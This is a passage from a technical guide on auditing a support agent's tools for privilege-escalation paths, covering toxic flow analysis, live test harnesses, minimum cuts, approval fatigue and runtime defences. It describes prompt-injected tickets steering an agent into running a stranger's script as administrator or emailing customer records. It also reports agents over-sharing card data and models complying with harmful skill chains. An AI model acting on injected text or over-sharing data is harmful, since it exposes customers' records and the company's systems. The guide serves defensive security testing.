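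| Path after read_ticket | Steps | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| write_note → run_script | 2 | Reports it first, because a stranger's text runs as an administrator |
| query_customers → write_note → run_script | 3 | Lists it as a longer route to the same harm |
| write_note → run_script → send_email | 3 | Adds it to the run_script finding |
| query_customers → write_note → run_script → send_email | 4 | Adds it to the run_script finding |
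| write_note → run_script → query_customers → send_email | 4 | Adds it to the run_script finding |
| query_customers → send_email | 2 | Reports it second, because customer records can go to any address |
| query_customers → write_note → read_note → send_email | 4 | Lists it as a delayed version of the same leak |
| write_note → read_note → query_customers → send_email | 4 | Lists it as a delayed version of the same leak |
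| write_note → read_note → send_email | 3 | Reports it third, because notes may contain other customers' details |
| send_email | 1 | Reports it if the context may already contain another customer's records |

The ranking orders paths by harm first. A script running as an administrator could by itself leak the customer database, so the three email paths that pass through run_script need no separate reports.

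Among paths with similar harm, those with the weakest guards rank highest. The support agent has no guards, so this criterion doesn't separate its paths. In another agent, an unguarded path should rank above one that needs a person's approval, and approval that people grant without reading the request should count as a weak guard.

Path length is only a tie-breaker. If each step independently worked 90% of the time, a two-step attack would succeed 81% of the time and a four-step attack 66%. But real steps are unlikely to be independent, and a longer path through a note has an advantage because every later session that reads the note gives the attack another chance.

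Whether the one-step path to send_email can leak private records depends on how the company starts the agent's sessions. If every ticket gets a fresh session, K is empty and the path carries only the outsider mark, as an ordinary reply does. If the agent works through a queue in one session, the previous customer's records may still be in its context. In that case, the path carries the private mark from the start and is the shortest way to leak those records. The company might also object to an outsider making its support desk email strangers, since this could be used for phishing. The auditor would then need a stricter R for messages to anyone except the customer who wrote the ticket.

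The ten simple paths leave out attacks that use a tool twice. An attacker could write a ticket that tells the agent to open another customer's ticket and email its contents. This attack requires an edge from read_ticket to itself, which the graph doesn't have. Once the auditor adds one, a search over marks can find the attack, because the second visit carries the private mark and so counts as a new state.

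The nine edges that represent influence over a note number add a one-step path from read_ticket to run_script. This path can only start a script already in the notes, so the auditor should rank it by the most harmful of those scripts, and below the path that lets a stranger supply the code.

### Toxic flow analysis

Commercial tools automate parts of this search. Invariant Labs, which the security company Snyk had recently acquired, proposed toxic flow analysis on 29 July 2025. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, recording how far to trust each tool, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The second identifies and scores the sequences that would breach security.

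Auditors can build the graph from configuration files, tool lists, and records of agents running in production. Production records can confirm that a flow happens, but a flow's absence from them is poor evidence that it can't happen, because an attacker may ask for a sequence of tool calls that no ordinary user has.

Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes ranking the method's findings by a score that can reflect the kind of data, how easy the attack is, how much the agent can access and where the data ends up. A path that sends production secrets to any web address therefore ranks above one that sends harmless metadata to an internal system. The explanation gives no formula or weights, so an auditor cannot reproduce the scores from it.

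Invariant Labs, the vendor, presented toxic flow analysis as the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications, but earlier work makes this claim hard to accept. Denning set out rules for tracking flows in 1976. For agents, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites Prompt Flow Integrity and Progent, two systems from spring 2025 that restrict what tool-calling agents may do while they run. Invariant Labs may have a better claim to novelty in predicting dangerous sequences before the agent runs, which is a different task.

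Outside the two companies, the software consultancy Thoughtworks described the technique as promising but still in its early stages in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025). In April 2026, it kept the technique's rating at "Assess" but strongly encouraged teams working with agents to use it, and reported similar dangers in skills.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two toxic flows for its scanner, MCP-scan. A data leak flow (TF001) requires tools that together supply the lethal trifecta. A destructive flow (TF002) requires a tool that returns untrusted content and one that can do irreversible damage. A single tool may fill several of these roles.

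Under these definitions, the support agent has a TF001 flow through read_ticket, query_customers and send_email, and a TF002 flow through read_ticket and run_script. The scanner could report the TF002 flow without any information about the notes database, because the definition requires only that both kinds of tool be present. However, it would have to classify run_script as destructive, and the tool's input format does not show that. If the company changed write_note to accept only four status codes, a ticket's text could no longer reach a script, but the agent would still meet the TF002 definition.

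Neither company's announcement of toxic flow analysis gives the share of reported flows that are real or the number of real flows the scanner misses, and neither does the scanner's documentation. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' tag-match baseline, which also joined components by their risk labels. About one in six attacks on its candidates succeeded. Snyk's scanner may check more than the published definitions require, so its results could be better.

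### What Snyk Agent Scan runs and sends

MCP-scan has since become Snyk Agent Scan. It searches a computer for agents, MCP servers and skills, and can start the local servers to get their tool descriptions. Starting a server runs whatever command its configuration file contains, so interactive scans require the user's permission before starting each one. Snyk recommends running servers from untrusted sources in a sandbox.

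Some checks run on the user's computer and others on Snyk's servers. The scanner sends Snyk the skills, the names of the agent applications, and the tools' names and descriptions. Snyk says it does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls. A company whose skills or tool descriptions reveal details of internal systems should still decide whether to share them.

The scanner has had gaps that could hide escalation paths. It once ignored tools built into the coding application Cursor, so it could not detect an attack in which a ticket from the project tracker Jira steered those tools. After Snyk Labs added them, the scanner could report a flow from Jira content, through tools that access private data, to outlets that included Cursor's terminal. According to Snyk, an earlier version also showed only the top three tools in a toxic flow unless the user asked for the full list. An auditor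 who addressed only those three might have left other tools that could serve the same role in the flow.

Snyk plans to retire version 0.5, which reports issue codes, and versions from 0.6 onwards use a different output format. According to Snyk's release announcement, the experimental agent-scan command in its main command-line program now reports risk indicators.

Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* documents a related product that monitors all of a company's computers. The product gives each MCP server separate risk indexes from 0 to 1,000, including indexes for untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, an index of 600 or more raises an issue. The documentation lists no index for flows between servers. If one server scored 500 for untrusted content and another 500 for private data, neither score would raise an issue, even if the two servers together gave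 an attacker a path.

This product also handles local servers differently, looking them up in Snyk's catalogue without starting them. A server missing from the catalogue gets the status "Discovery only" and no risk assessment. Servers that the support company wrote for itself would probably fall into this group.

### Permissions spread over several agents

A company may divide work among several agents whose individual permissions look modest. Parisel proposes a way to check such a system during design, using the agents' permissions and a map of the organisation. He calls the goal "least autonomy", by analogy with least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the permissions its task requires.

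The company arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual resources. For actions a and b on two different resources, Parisel defines a distance, which he calls the blast radius:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as zero. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. Ignoring sensitivity, the distance is 1/2 for resources in different divisions and 1/8 for those in different departments of one division. Each further level they share divides the distance by four. F can at most double the distance, so a pair that shares one more level always has a smaller distance, whatever its sensitivity.

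Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can message each other. Parisel assumes that messages carry influence both ways, since even a reply to a delegated task could contain a prompt injection. For a meeting through a shared resource, the influence potential Φ(U → V) is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For agents that exchange messages, the calculation includes all their actions. The graph has an arrow from U to V if Φ(U → V) is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

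An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Suppose the support company had one agent handle tickets and write notes, and another run maintenance scripts. The ticket agent would have no administrator permissions, but its effective autonomy would include running scripts if the arrow between the two agents met the threshold.

A system satisfies least autonomy under three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a second limit, τ. The company must have authorised every arrow. And no two agents may show any of these patterns, which Parisel calls collusion although they require no intent:

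| Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|
| Authorization composition | U can approve access that V uses, and U can influence V |
| Decision manipulation | U can approve access that V uses, and V can influence U |
| Cross-domain exposure | U can influence V, and their effective autonomy spans areas that company policy keeps apart |

The first two patterns involve the power to grant approval, which is easy to overlook when labelling tools. An agent that cannot read customer records may still be able to approve another agent's access to them, so an auditor should count granting approval as a possible privileged action.

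Parisel evaluates the theory only on an invented company with ten agents and does not measure false alarms. The model leaves out timing and conditional approvals, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a resource and deleting it. Its paths show only that one agent can be reached from another by following arrows. Each arrow may depend on a different resource, so nothing necessarily travels the whole path. An auditor could use the model to choose which groups of agents to examine, then search their tools for actual escalation paths.

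The invented company also shows a problem with the threshold. One of its agents writes evidence to a queue, and another reads that evidence before deciding whether to release something to the first. This is decision manipulation, and the model draws an arrow for it because Φ is 0.21875, exactly equal to θ. But that value comes from the distance between a market-risk report the requesting agent can write and a deployment policy the deciding agent can read, not from the shared queue. If the deciding agent lost access to the deployment policy, Φ would fall to about 0.055 and the arrow would disappear, even though the requesting agent would still be writing the evidence for its own approval. An auditor looking for agents that can influence their own approvals should start with θ set to zero, because every meeting then produces an arrow.

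## Testing whether a path works in the running agent

The support agent's most serious path runs from read_ticket through write_note to run_script. According to the graph, a stranger's text could follow this path and be executed with administrator privileges, but nobody has yet seen it happen.

For the attack to work, the agent must make the calls in this order, saving the ticket's text and later running the note. The text must also survive each step, since a script that the agent summarises before saving will probably not run. Finally, the script must have its intended effect, which it won't if the network blocks it or the account lacks a permission. The chance of success is the product of these probabilities:

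P(attack) = P(calls) × P(content survives | calls) × P(effect | calls and content)

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* uses a shorter version, r = a × q, where a is the chance that the agent follows the path and q is the chance that following it ends in harm. Separating the two helps an auditor interpret test results, because a new model can change the value of a even when the tools stay the same.

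### Two checks that need no live agent

The least demanding test sends a harmless marker along the recorded path. In KnotScryer, Li and colleagues attach a label such as "untrusted-content" to the chain's first output and replay the steps saved during the search. The label has to reach a concrete effect, and the program rejects the chain if sanitization, declassification or an authorisation check stops it first. This rules out chains whose steps each looked dangerous but never carried the data from one end to the other. Replay gives the same answer every time and took about 0.1 seconds for the popular skills.

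However, a replay doesn't run the agent. It moves the marker through KnotScryer's description of the skills, so any mistake in the description also affects the test. If the support company's auditor had wrongly recorded that write_note accepts only status codes, the replay would stop at write_note and rule out a path that works in the running agent.

The next test is whether a single task would connect the steps. KnotScryer uses a language model to judge whether the agent could make sense of each output, whether a plausible task would lead it to fill each input, and whether all the steps could belong to that task. The model can confirm or downgrade a chain, but cannot add one. A person can make the same judgement. For example, an employee might ask the support agent to work through the ticket queue, save any useful fixes as notes and run the one for the slow website, a task that connects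 all three tools.

A path can fail this test and still be dangerous, because planted text may give the agent a reason to make a call even when the user's task does not. The judge may also be wrong. In their study of ClawHub skill pairs, Wang and colleagues had a person check every verdict from their two models, because models with similar training might make the same mistake. The auditor can use these judgements to decide which paths to test first.

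### Running the path in an isolated copy

The strongest test runs the real agent, with its usual model, tools and settings, in an isolated copy of its environment filled with fake data. Li and colleagues used one machine as the attacker's server, which hosted the planted content and received any stolen data, and a second machine to run the agent. All traffic stayed on a local network.

The support company would need a ticket system with fictional customers, a mail server that stores messages without delivering them, and an administrator account with no permissions outside the copy. Inside the copy, that account needs the same permissions as the real one, or the last step may fail for a reason that doesn't apply to the real agent. The planted script should do something harmless but easy to see, such as creating an empty file with an unusual name.

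An auditor can trace content through a live run by putting a distinctive string in it, but the software around the agent may remove the string before the model sees it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of tracing agents through strings planted in web content, measured how often such strings survive ordinary processing. Of the 30 tested, the eight that survived most often each got through more than 60% of the time, even when a language model extracted the content first. Strings in file names and visible text survived better than those in metadata and hidden form fields. An auditor who put the marker in metadata might lose it and wrongly conclude that the path was closed.

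Rewording can also remove a string but keep the meaning, as in the patient note from Cai and colleagues. The fake records should therefore contain memorable facts as well as random strings. If a fictional customer once ordered 412 garden gnomes, the auditor will recognise that order in a paraphrase.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as success. Li and colleagues counted a run when the agent executed the chain's last skill. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* sets a stricter condition for chains in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it:

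success = discover(t) ∧ side_effect(t) ∧ uses_discovered_target(t)

A run counts only if the first skill finds a target t and the second makes a change in the test environment that affects t. It doesn't count if the agent only describes the action or uses the two skills on unrelated things. For the support agent, the unusual file must appear, and the call to run_script must name the note containing the ticket's text. If the agent ran some other note, the ticket may have influenced its choice of script, but the stranger's code did not run.

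Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories and reported only two weaknesses that depended on a combination of skills. They confirmed both with working test attacks. One combined a skill that retrieves conversation history with another that sends Slack messages. Wang and colleagues' rule flagged far more cases in a collection of similar size, though the skills and methods were different.

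### Control runs with one tool removed

If the unusual file appears, the auditor knows the script ran but not whether it arrived by the suspected path. The agent may have used another route, or the employee's request alone may have caused the script to run. A control run repeats the test with one tool removed and everything else unchanged. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) uses matched controls that remove only the item under study and keep the user's task, the requested result and all unrelated settings the same.

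*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* shows how informative such controls can be. The researchers wrote 150 cases, each pairing a skill that finds something with one that acts on it, and ran every case five times on each of nine models. On average, the harmful result occurred in 0% of runs with only the first skill, 1.4% with only the second, and 33.6% with both.

The rates behind this average varied widely between models. With both skills available, DeepSeek-V4 produced the harmful result in 91.5% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 1.3% of runs with both skills and 1.7% with only the second, so for that model the controls provide no evidence that combining the skills added danger. All the runs took place in a mock environment, without the permission checks and other complications of a real deployment.

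For the support agent, the auditor would learn little from removing run_script, because the administrator account can't run a note without it. Removing write_note would be more informative. If the file still appears, the ticket's text reached the script by a route missing from the graph. A dummy write_note that reports success but saves nothing is better still, because removing a tool also removes its description from the model's context, which might change the agent's behaviour in other ways.

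A second control keeps all the tools but replaces the planted ticket with an ordinary one. If the agent still makes the same calls, the planted text didn't cause them. Wang and colleagues' trials with no skills installed similarly showed that the combination of skills could not explain the models' compliance.

The auditor should also check that the agent used the tool in the original run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test task in which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under study. A researcher could not learn anything about the tool's effect by removing it from such a task.

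### ChainFuzzer

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) automated live testing of 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. In its main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's machine.

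ChainFuzzer works backward from dangerous operations. It searches the tools' source code for places that run a command, evaluate code, make a web request, query a database or render a template. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can influence that operation, which left 199 of the 998. It then looks for earlier tools that could have supplied the dangerous input, using two rules:

| Dependency | When ChainFuzzer connects two tools | Example |
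|---|---|---|
| Direct | The second tool can take a field that the first returns | A search returns a web address, and a download tool opens it |
| Carrier-borne | The first tool saves content that the second can later read or execute | One tool writes a file, and another runs it |

The second rule would probably connect write_note to run_script. Both rules link too many tools, so a language model then discarded chains of tools that no realistic task would use together. This left 2,388 candidates.

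The researchers checked the graph by examining ten chains from each application. They judged 714 of the 740 edges correct (96.49%) and found that 183 of the 200 chains had no wrong edge (91.50%). The second figure is lower because a single wrong edge makes the whole chain wrong. Neither figure measures how many real chains the program missed.

A language model then writes a user request meant to lead the agent through each chain. ChainFuzzer runs the agent, compares its calls with the intended ones, and has the model repair the request where they differ. In a sample of 200 chains, the first drafts worked in 27.05% of runs and the repaired requests in 95.45%. The researchers accepted a request only after it worked five times in a row, and they obtained one for 2,213 chains. They then ran the agents with test inputs, varying them because models refuse some.

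ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 faults in 19 of the 20 applications. Because 302 of the faults needed several tools, testing one tool at a time would have missed most of them. But ChainFuzzer's requests specify which steps the agent should take and in what order, which few real users would do. The results show that the chains work when somebody asks for them, but they don't show how often an ordinary request would trigger one.

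The evidence required for the final effect also varies by type of fault. For code, database and template faults, ChainFuzzer had to observe an effect. For command faults, which make up 121 of the 365, the test input only had to influence the arguments of a function that runs commands.

Some of the tests assumed a malicious user, while others planted content where a tool would read it:

| Type of fault | Malicious user | Planted content | Total |
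|---|---|---|---|
| Running a command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Running code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Requests to internal addresses | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Database queries | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Templates | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

The 140 faults from planted content are closest to the escalation paths in a tool-graph audit. A malicious user matters when the agent has more power than that user, such as when a customer gets a hosted agent to run commands on the company's server. Someone who makes their own agent run a command on their own laptop usually gains nothing.

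Wu and colleagues don't say how the 302 multi-tool faults divide between the two kinds of attacker. Their totals imply that between 77 and 140 of them involve planted content, since at most 63 of the 140 planted-content faults can be single-tool faults. All the applications ran on GPT-5.1, so the totals might differ with another model.

### AgentRaft and leaks without an attacker

Private data can also leak in a test where nobody has planted anything. *AgentRaft* studies this problem, which it calls data over-exposure. In its example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the whole transaction record and sends the card number and security code as well.

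AgentRaft first builds a graph of the functions an agent can call. It keeps a pair of functions if the type one returns matches, contains, is part of, or can be converted into the type the other accepts. A language model then checks whether the first function's output is relevant to the second. The researchers checked the graph and found that 301 of its 312 edges were correct and that 20 edges were missing.

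The program finds every route through this graph from a function that reads user data to one that sends data to a third party. For each route it writes requests that name exactly what the user wants to share, runs them, and records the data at each step. The over-exposed data is

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first function retrieved, and D_trans is everything that reached the third party. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the final function needs to complete its task. The backslash means "except for". In the payment example, the date and amount belong to D_int, which leaves the card number and security code in D_OE.

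D_nec is the hardest part to determine because it depends on the task. Three language models vote on it, guided by privacy laws from the European Union, California and China. On one test agent, the vote wrongly flagged four data fields, compared with between 32 and 42 for single models.

The researchers built four agents from real tools and tested 608 chains with about five requests each. In 347 chains (57.07%), at least one request led the agent to share too much. Overall, the agents shared too much in 38.15% of requests. The leaks were concentrated in those 347 chains, which leaked in about two-thirds of their runs. These rates may not hold for commercial products because the researchers assembled the agents themselves and used invented user data.

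Over-sharing differs from escalation because no outsider has influenced the call. The user had permission to read the record and chose the recipient, but the agent misjudged how much to send. In the path search, the data reaches send_email with the private mark but not the outsider mark. Such a leak doesn't show that a stranger can direct the agent, but the company should still fix it, perhaps by having the tool return fewer fields.

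Over-sharing and privilege escalation can look identical in a log. If a planted ticket leads the support agent to email a customer's full record, the auditor should repeat the run with an ordinary ticket. If the agent still sends the full record, it is over-sharing. If it sends the full record only when the ticket contains the planted text, and to an address from that text, the test has confirmed an escalation path. Passing an over-sharing test such as AgentRaft's doesn't rule out an escalation path, because the agent may still follow an attacker's instructions.

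### Reading a failed test

When the unusual file doesn't appear, the auditor has to find out where the run stopped.

| What the log shows | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the planted ticket | The test didn't start |
| The agent read the ticket but made other calls | This task and this wording did not set off the path |
| The agent refused | This model refused this request in this run |
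| The agent changed the script while saving it | The content did not survive this time |
| run_script executed the note but no file appeared | A permission or a fault in the test setup may have stopped the effect |
| The isolated copy could not run a tool | Nobody has tested the path |

The last case needs its own label in the audit. Gandhi and colleagues could not test fixes for two of their 55 findings because the sandbox prevented installation, and they reported those results as unverified. Wu and colleagues warn that a chain ending in a web request may fail only because the test network blocks outgoing traffic or a login is missing.

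A poorly written user request can also make a real fault look like a false alarm. When Wu and colleagues turned off the step that repairs requests, ChainFuzzer confirmed 96 faults instead of 365. The other 269 still existed, but the agent did not follow the chains reliably enough to reveal them.

Even a good test can fail by chance, because a model may choose different calls each time it runs. If a path works with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

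P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A path that works 10% of the time has a 0.9²⁰ chance of escaping 20 runs, or about 12%.

| How often the path works | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | Almost never | 5 |
| 10% | 73% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 299 |

A path that fails 20 times in a row could still work up to about 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Gandhi and colleagues replayed each attack three times after applying a fix. Three failures are good evidence that the fix works if the attack used to succeed nearly every time, but an attack that succeeded one time in ten would fail all three replays 73% of the time even without a fix.

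The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and 20 copies of the same test may not be. If the model always refuses a particular wording, repeating it adds almost no information about the path. The auditor should spread the runs over several user tasks and planted tickets, and report the number of each.

Repeated attempts may also make a path with a low success rate a significant risk to the company. If a path works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who files 100 tickets has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone can write to this support desk for free, so the auditor shouldn't dismiss a path because it works only occasionally.

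Refusals are especially easy to misread. Wang and colleagues asked three Claude models directly to download and run a program, with the relevant skills installed. Haiku 4.5 started the task in all 39 trials and carried out both steps in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The skills and the possible path were the same for all three models, so an attack that one model refuses could work after a company switches to another.

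The same model may also behave differently on another path. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful chain in the paired-skill experiment when the request used neutral wording. But in a separate experiment in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, it agreed to a harmful installation in all 401 trials when another skill had endorsed the installation, and in none of 401 without the endorsement. A refusal in a short test is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when its context contains a reassuring note.

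If all 20 runs on the support agent fail, the auditor should write "not reproduced in 20 runs" beside the path, along with the model version, agent settings and tasks used. The path stays in the graph because write_note still saves whatever text the agent gives it, and run_script still executes any note as an administrator.

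## Closing the paths and keeping them closed

To close an escalation path, the support company has to change a tool, a credential, a store or the way the agent works. Most of these changes also remove something useful, so the auditor should look for the ones that close the most paths while least reducing the work the agent can do.

### Six repairs and their costs

| Repair | In the support agent | What the company gives up |
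|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | Take away run_script | Staff have to run maintenance scripts themselves |
| Narrow a credential | Run scripts under an account that can only clear temporary files and restart the website | Somebody has to add a permission for each new kind of job |
| Split the work | Give run_script to a second agent with its own notes | The agent that reads a complaint can no longer fix the fault |
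| Replace free text with fixed fields | Let write_note accept only a ticket number and one of four status codes | Notes no longer hold any detail |
| Separate the stores | Keep scripts in a store that the agent cannot write to | A person has to review every new script |
| Require approval | Ask an employee before each call to run_script | Staff time and attention |

Removing run_script closes five of the ten paths from read_ticket: the two that end at run_script and the three that continue to send_email. A company that needs the tool occasionally can remove it for the tasks that don't require it. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, gives evidence that restricting tools this way can have very little effect on how many tasks the agent completes. He re-scored published runs of AgentDojo, a test set of simulated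 office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. In one defence, a language model read the task and chose the relevant tools before the agent started. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of attack-free tasks, compared with 67.1% when it had every tool. The filter would not help when the task itself requires a script.

Narrowing a credential limits the damage an attacker can do through a path but leaves the path open. A stranger who can run code under a restricted account has still gained a privilege, but can no longer copy the customer database. Sandboxing has a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

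Splitting the work between two agents doesn't close the path if they still share a store. A maintenance agent that never reads a ticket will still execute a planted script if its run_script tool reads the ticket agent's notes. Messages between the agents need the same scrutiny.

With fixed fields, the auditor can calculate how much information an attacker can pass through. A choice among four status codes carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is enough to pick one of four outcomes but not to hold a script. Each field has to accept only a narrow set of values, because a "location" field that accepts any text can carry anything the note it replaced could.

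### Minimum cuts

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from one tool to another. The minimum cut is the cheapest such set:

minimise Σ cost(e) over the edges e in C, such that the graph without C has no path from s to t

Here s is the tool where the flow starts, t is the tool it must not reach, and cost(e) is whatever the company loses by closing edge e. If cost(e) is the same for every edge, the number of edges in the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes from s to t that share no edges. The auditor can use this result, Menger's theorem, to check whether removing one edge could be enough.

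The run_script tool has one incoming edge, from write_note through the notes database, and both paths from read_ticket to run_script cross it. If run_script reads only from a store of reviewed scripts, that edge disappears, which closes both paths and the three email paths that pass through run_script. Removing the tool would close the same five paths, but this repair lets the agent keep both its notes and its scripts. The reviewer must approve the exact version that will run, and nobody may change it afterwards. An outsider might still influence which reviewed script the agent chooses, so the reviewer should also consider what each script would do if run at the wrong time.

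Stopping the leak of customer records requires removing more than one edge. Records can go straight from query_customers to send_email, or the agent can save them with write_note, retrieve them with read_note and email them later. These two routes share no edge, so the company has to cut the direct edge and also break the route through the notes. Once run_script has its own store, the company can break the notes route at any of its three edges.

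But cutting the direct edge would stop the agent from telling customers about their own orders. The company can instead keep the edge and guard send_email itself, which covers every route into the tool. If the guard only checks that the email is going to the person who wrote the ticket, an attacker can write a ticket and receive somebody else's records in the reply. The guard would also have to recognise other customers' details in the message, which software can easily miss once the agent has reworded them.

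It may be easier to keep those details away from the agent. The company could change query_customers to take a ticket number instead of filter text and return only the record of the customer who wrote that ticket. It could limit read_ticket and read_note in the same way, and start a new session for each ticket. The remaining five paths would keep all their edges, but none would carry the private mark that makes an email a privileged action. The agent could no longer answer questions about two customers, and the protection would depend on the ticket system correctly identifying who wrote each ticket.

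Software can also compute cuts while an agent is running. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this before every tool call. Its program traces where the call's arguments came from and assigns each edge a capacity. If the program can block an edge of the pending call, that edge's capacity is the cost of blocking it. Every other edge gets infinite capacity, because a call that has already run can't be undone. On one test set, the program proposed 5,842 cuts, but none resulted in it editing a call and letting the edited version run.

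On a sample of AgentDojo cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B, cutting paths this way reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it also reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. A separate check, which compared the effects of each call with what the user had authorised, also stopped every attack and left completion at 64.6%. A path from untrusted text to a powerful tool is therefore a poor reason to block a call unless the system also checks what the call would do.

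### What approval is worth

Requiring human approval looks like the least disruptive repair because the agent keeps every tool and every edge. How well it works depends on whether people notice a dangerous request among the harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones.

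A test with commands known to be dangerous gives a clearer answer. According to Hyrax, a software blog that relays Anthropic's results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default for many customers, so it had a stake in the outcome. Still, the decline within a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many.

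Approval that catches 13.6% of attacks barely changes the risk. A path that succeeds 10% of the time without approval would still succeed about 8.6% of the time with it.

Prompts can also leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 80 of them the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets any code in the file run. A prompt for run_script would have the same fault if it showed only a note number. It should show the script, who wrote the text in it and the account that will run it.

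Refusing one call may not close a path. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request. If an employee refuses to let the support agent email a customer's record, the agent might save the record in a note and email the note later. The study also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool that learns from them could wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

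*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interruption works for slow or reversible mistakes, but a script with administrator permissions may finish before anyone reacts. Users can also write rules in advance to reduce prompts. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

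The support company should therefore require approval only for run_script, which staff rarely need. If it also required approval for every email, each ticket would produce a prompt, and staff would soon stop reading the prompts.

### Enforcement while the agent runs

Some paths have to stay open, because a support agent is useful only if the customer's ticket can shape the reply. The company can check each flow along these paths as it happens.

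*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent plans the work and holds the full credentials but doesn't see untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, the system stores it and shows the trusted agent a placeholder, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can use the placeholder in a later call, and the system puts the original text back just before the call runs. To extract a date or a name from the text, the trusted agent asks the untrusted agent, which has minimal permissions, and gets the answer as another placeholder. The system alerts the user before stored text enters a privileged call or the final answer, and before the trusted agent follows it as an instruction.

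Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) on AgentDojo and on AgentBench OS, a set of command-line tasks to which they added attacks. No attack succeeded on either, but they counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI raised an alert, since the user might refuse. A user who approved the wrong alert would let the attack through. PFI averaged 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for a system that prompts the user about every call, which should reduce fatigue. Task completion fell by about 20 percentage points on both benchmarks. Of 108 tasks that only the undefended agent completed, 54.6% failed under PFI because the model used placeholders incorrectly.

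*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* introduced SEAgent in January 2026. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules override the choices of individual users and programs. The operator labels each tool by what it acts on, its type of action (read, write or execute), how sensitive that action is, and how trustworthy and private its output is. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the data flows and compares it with forbidden patterns. If a rule matches, SEAgent usually blocks the call without asking the user. Otherwise, the call goes ahead. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive write or execution if unverified external content appears earlier on the path.

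SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo and another test set, InjecAgent, but the researchers measured its usefulness on API-Bank, which contains no attacks. There, SEAgent made 71.3% of tool calls correctly in two-tool tasks, compared with 79.3% for an undefended agent. It did slightly better than the undefended agent on tasks with one tool or with three or more. In a further test with several agents, the researchers switched the rules off, so those completion rates don't show how the rules affect task completion.

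If the company labels tickets as external, the rule would probably block every reply from the support agent, because send_email acts on the outside world after the agent has read a ticket. If the company labels tickets as local because they sit in its own database, the rule would not stop a planted script.

In July 2026, a team at Microsoft proposed that a chain should hold only the permissions common to every tool in it. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, combine the tools' policies before the session starts, using rules that include these:

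C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

φ = max(φ₁, …, φₙ)

Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

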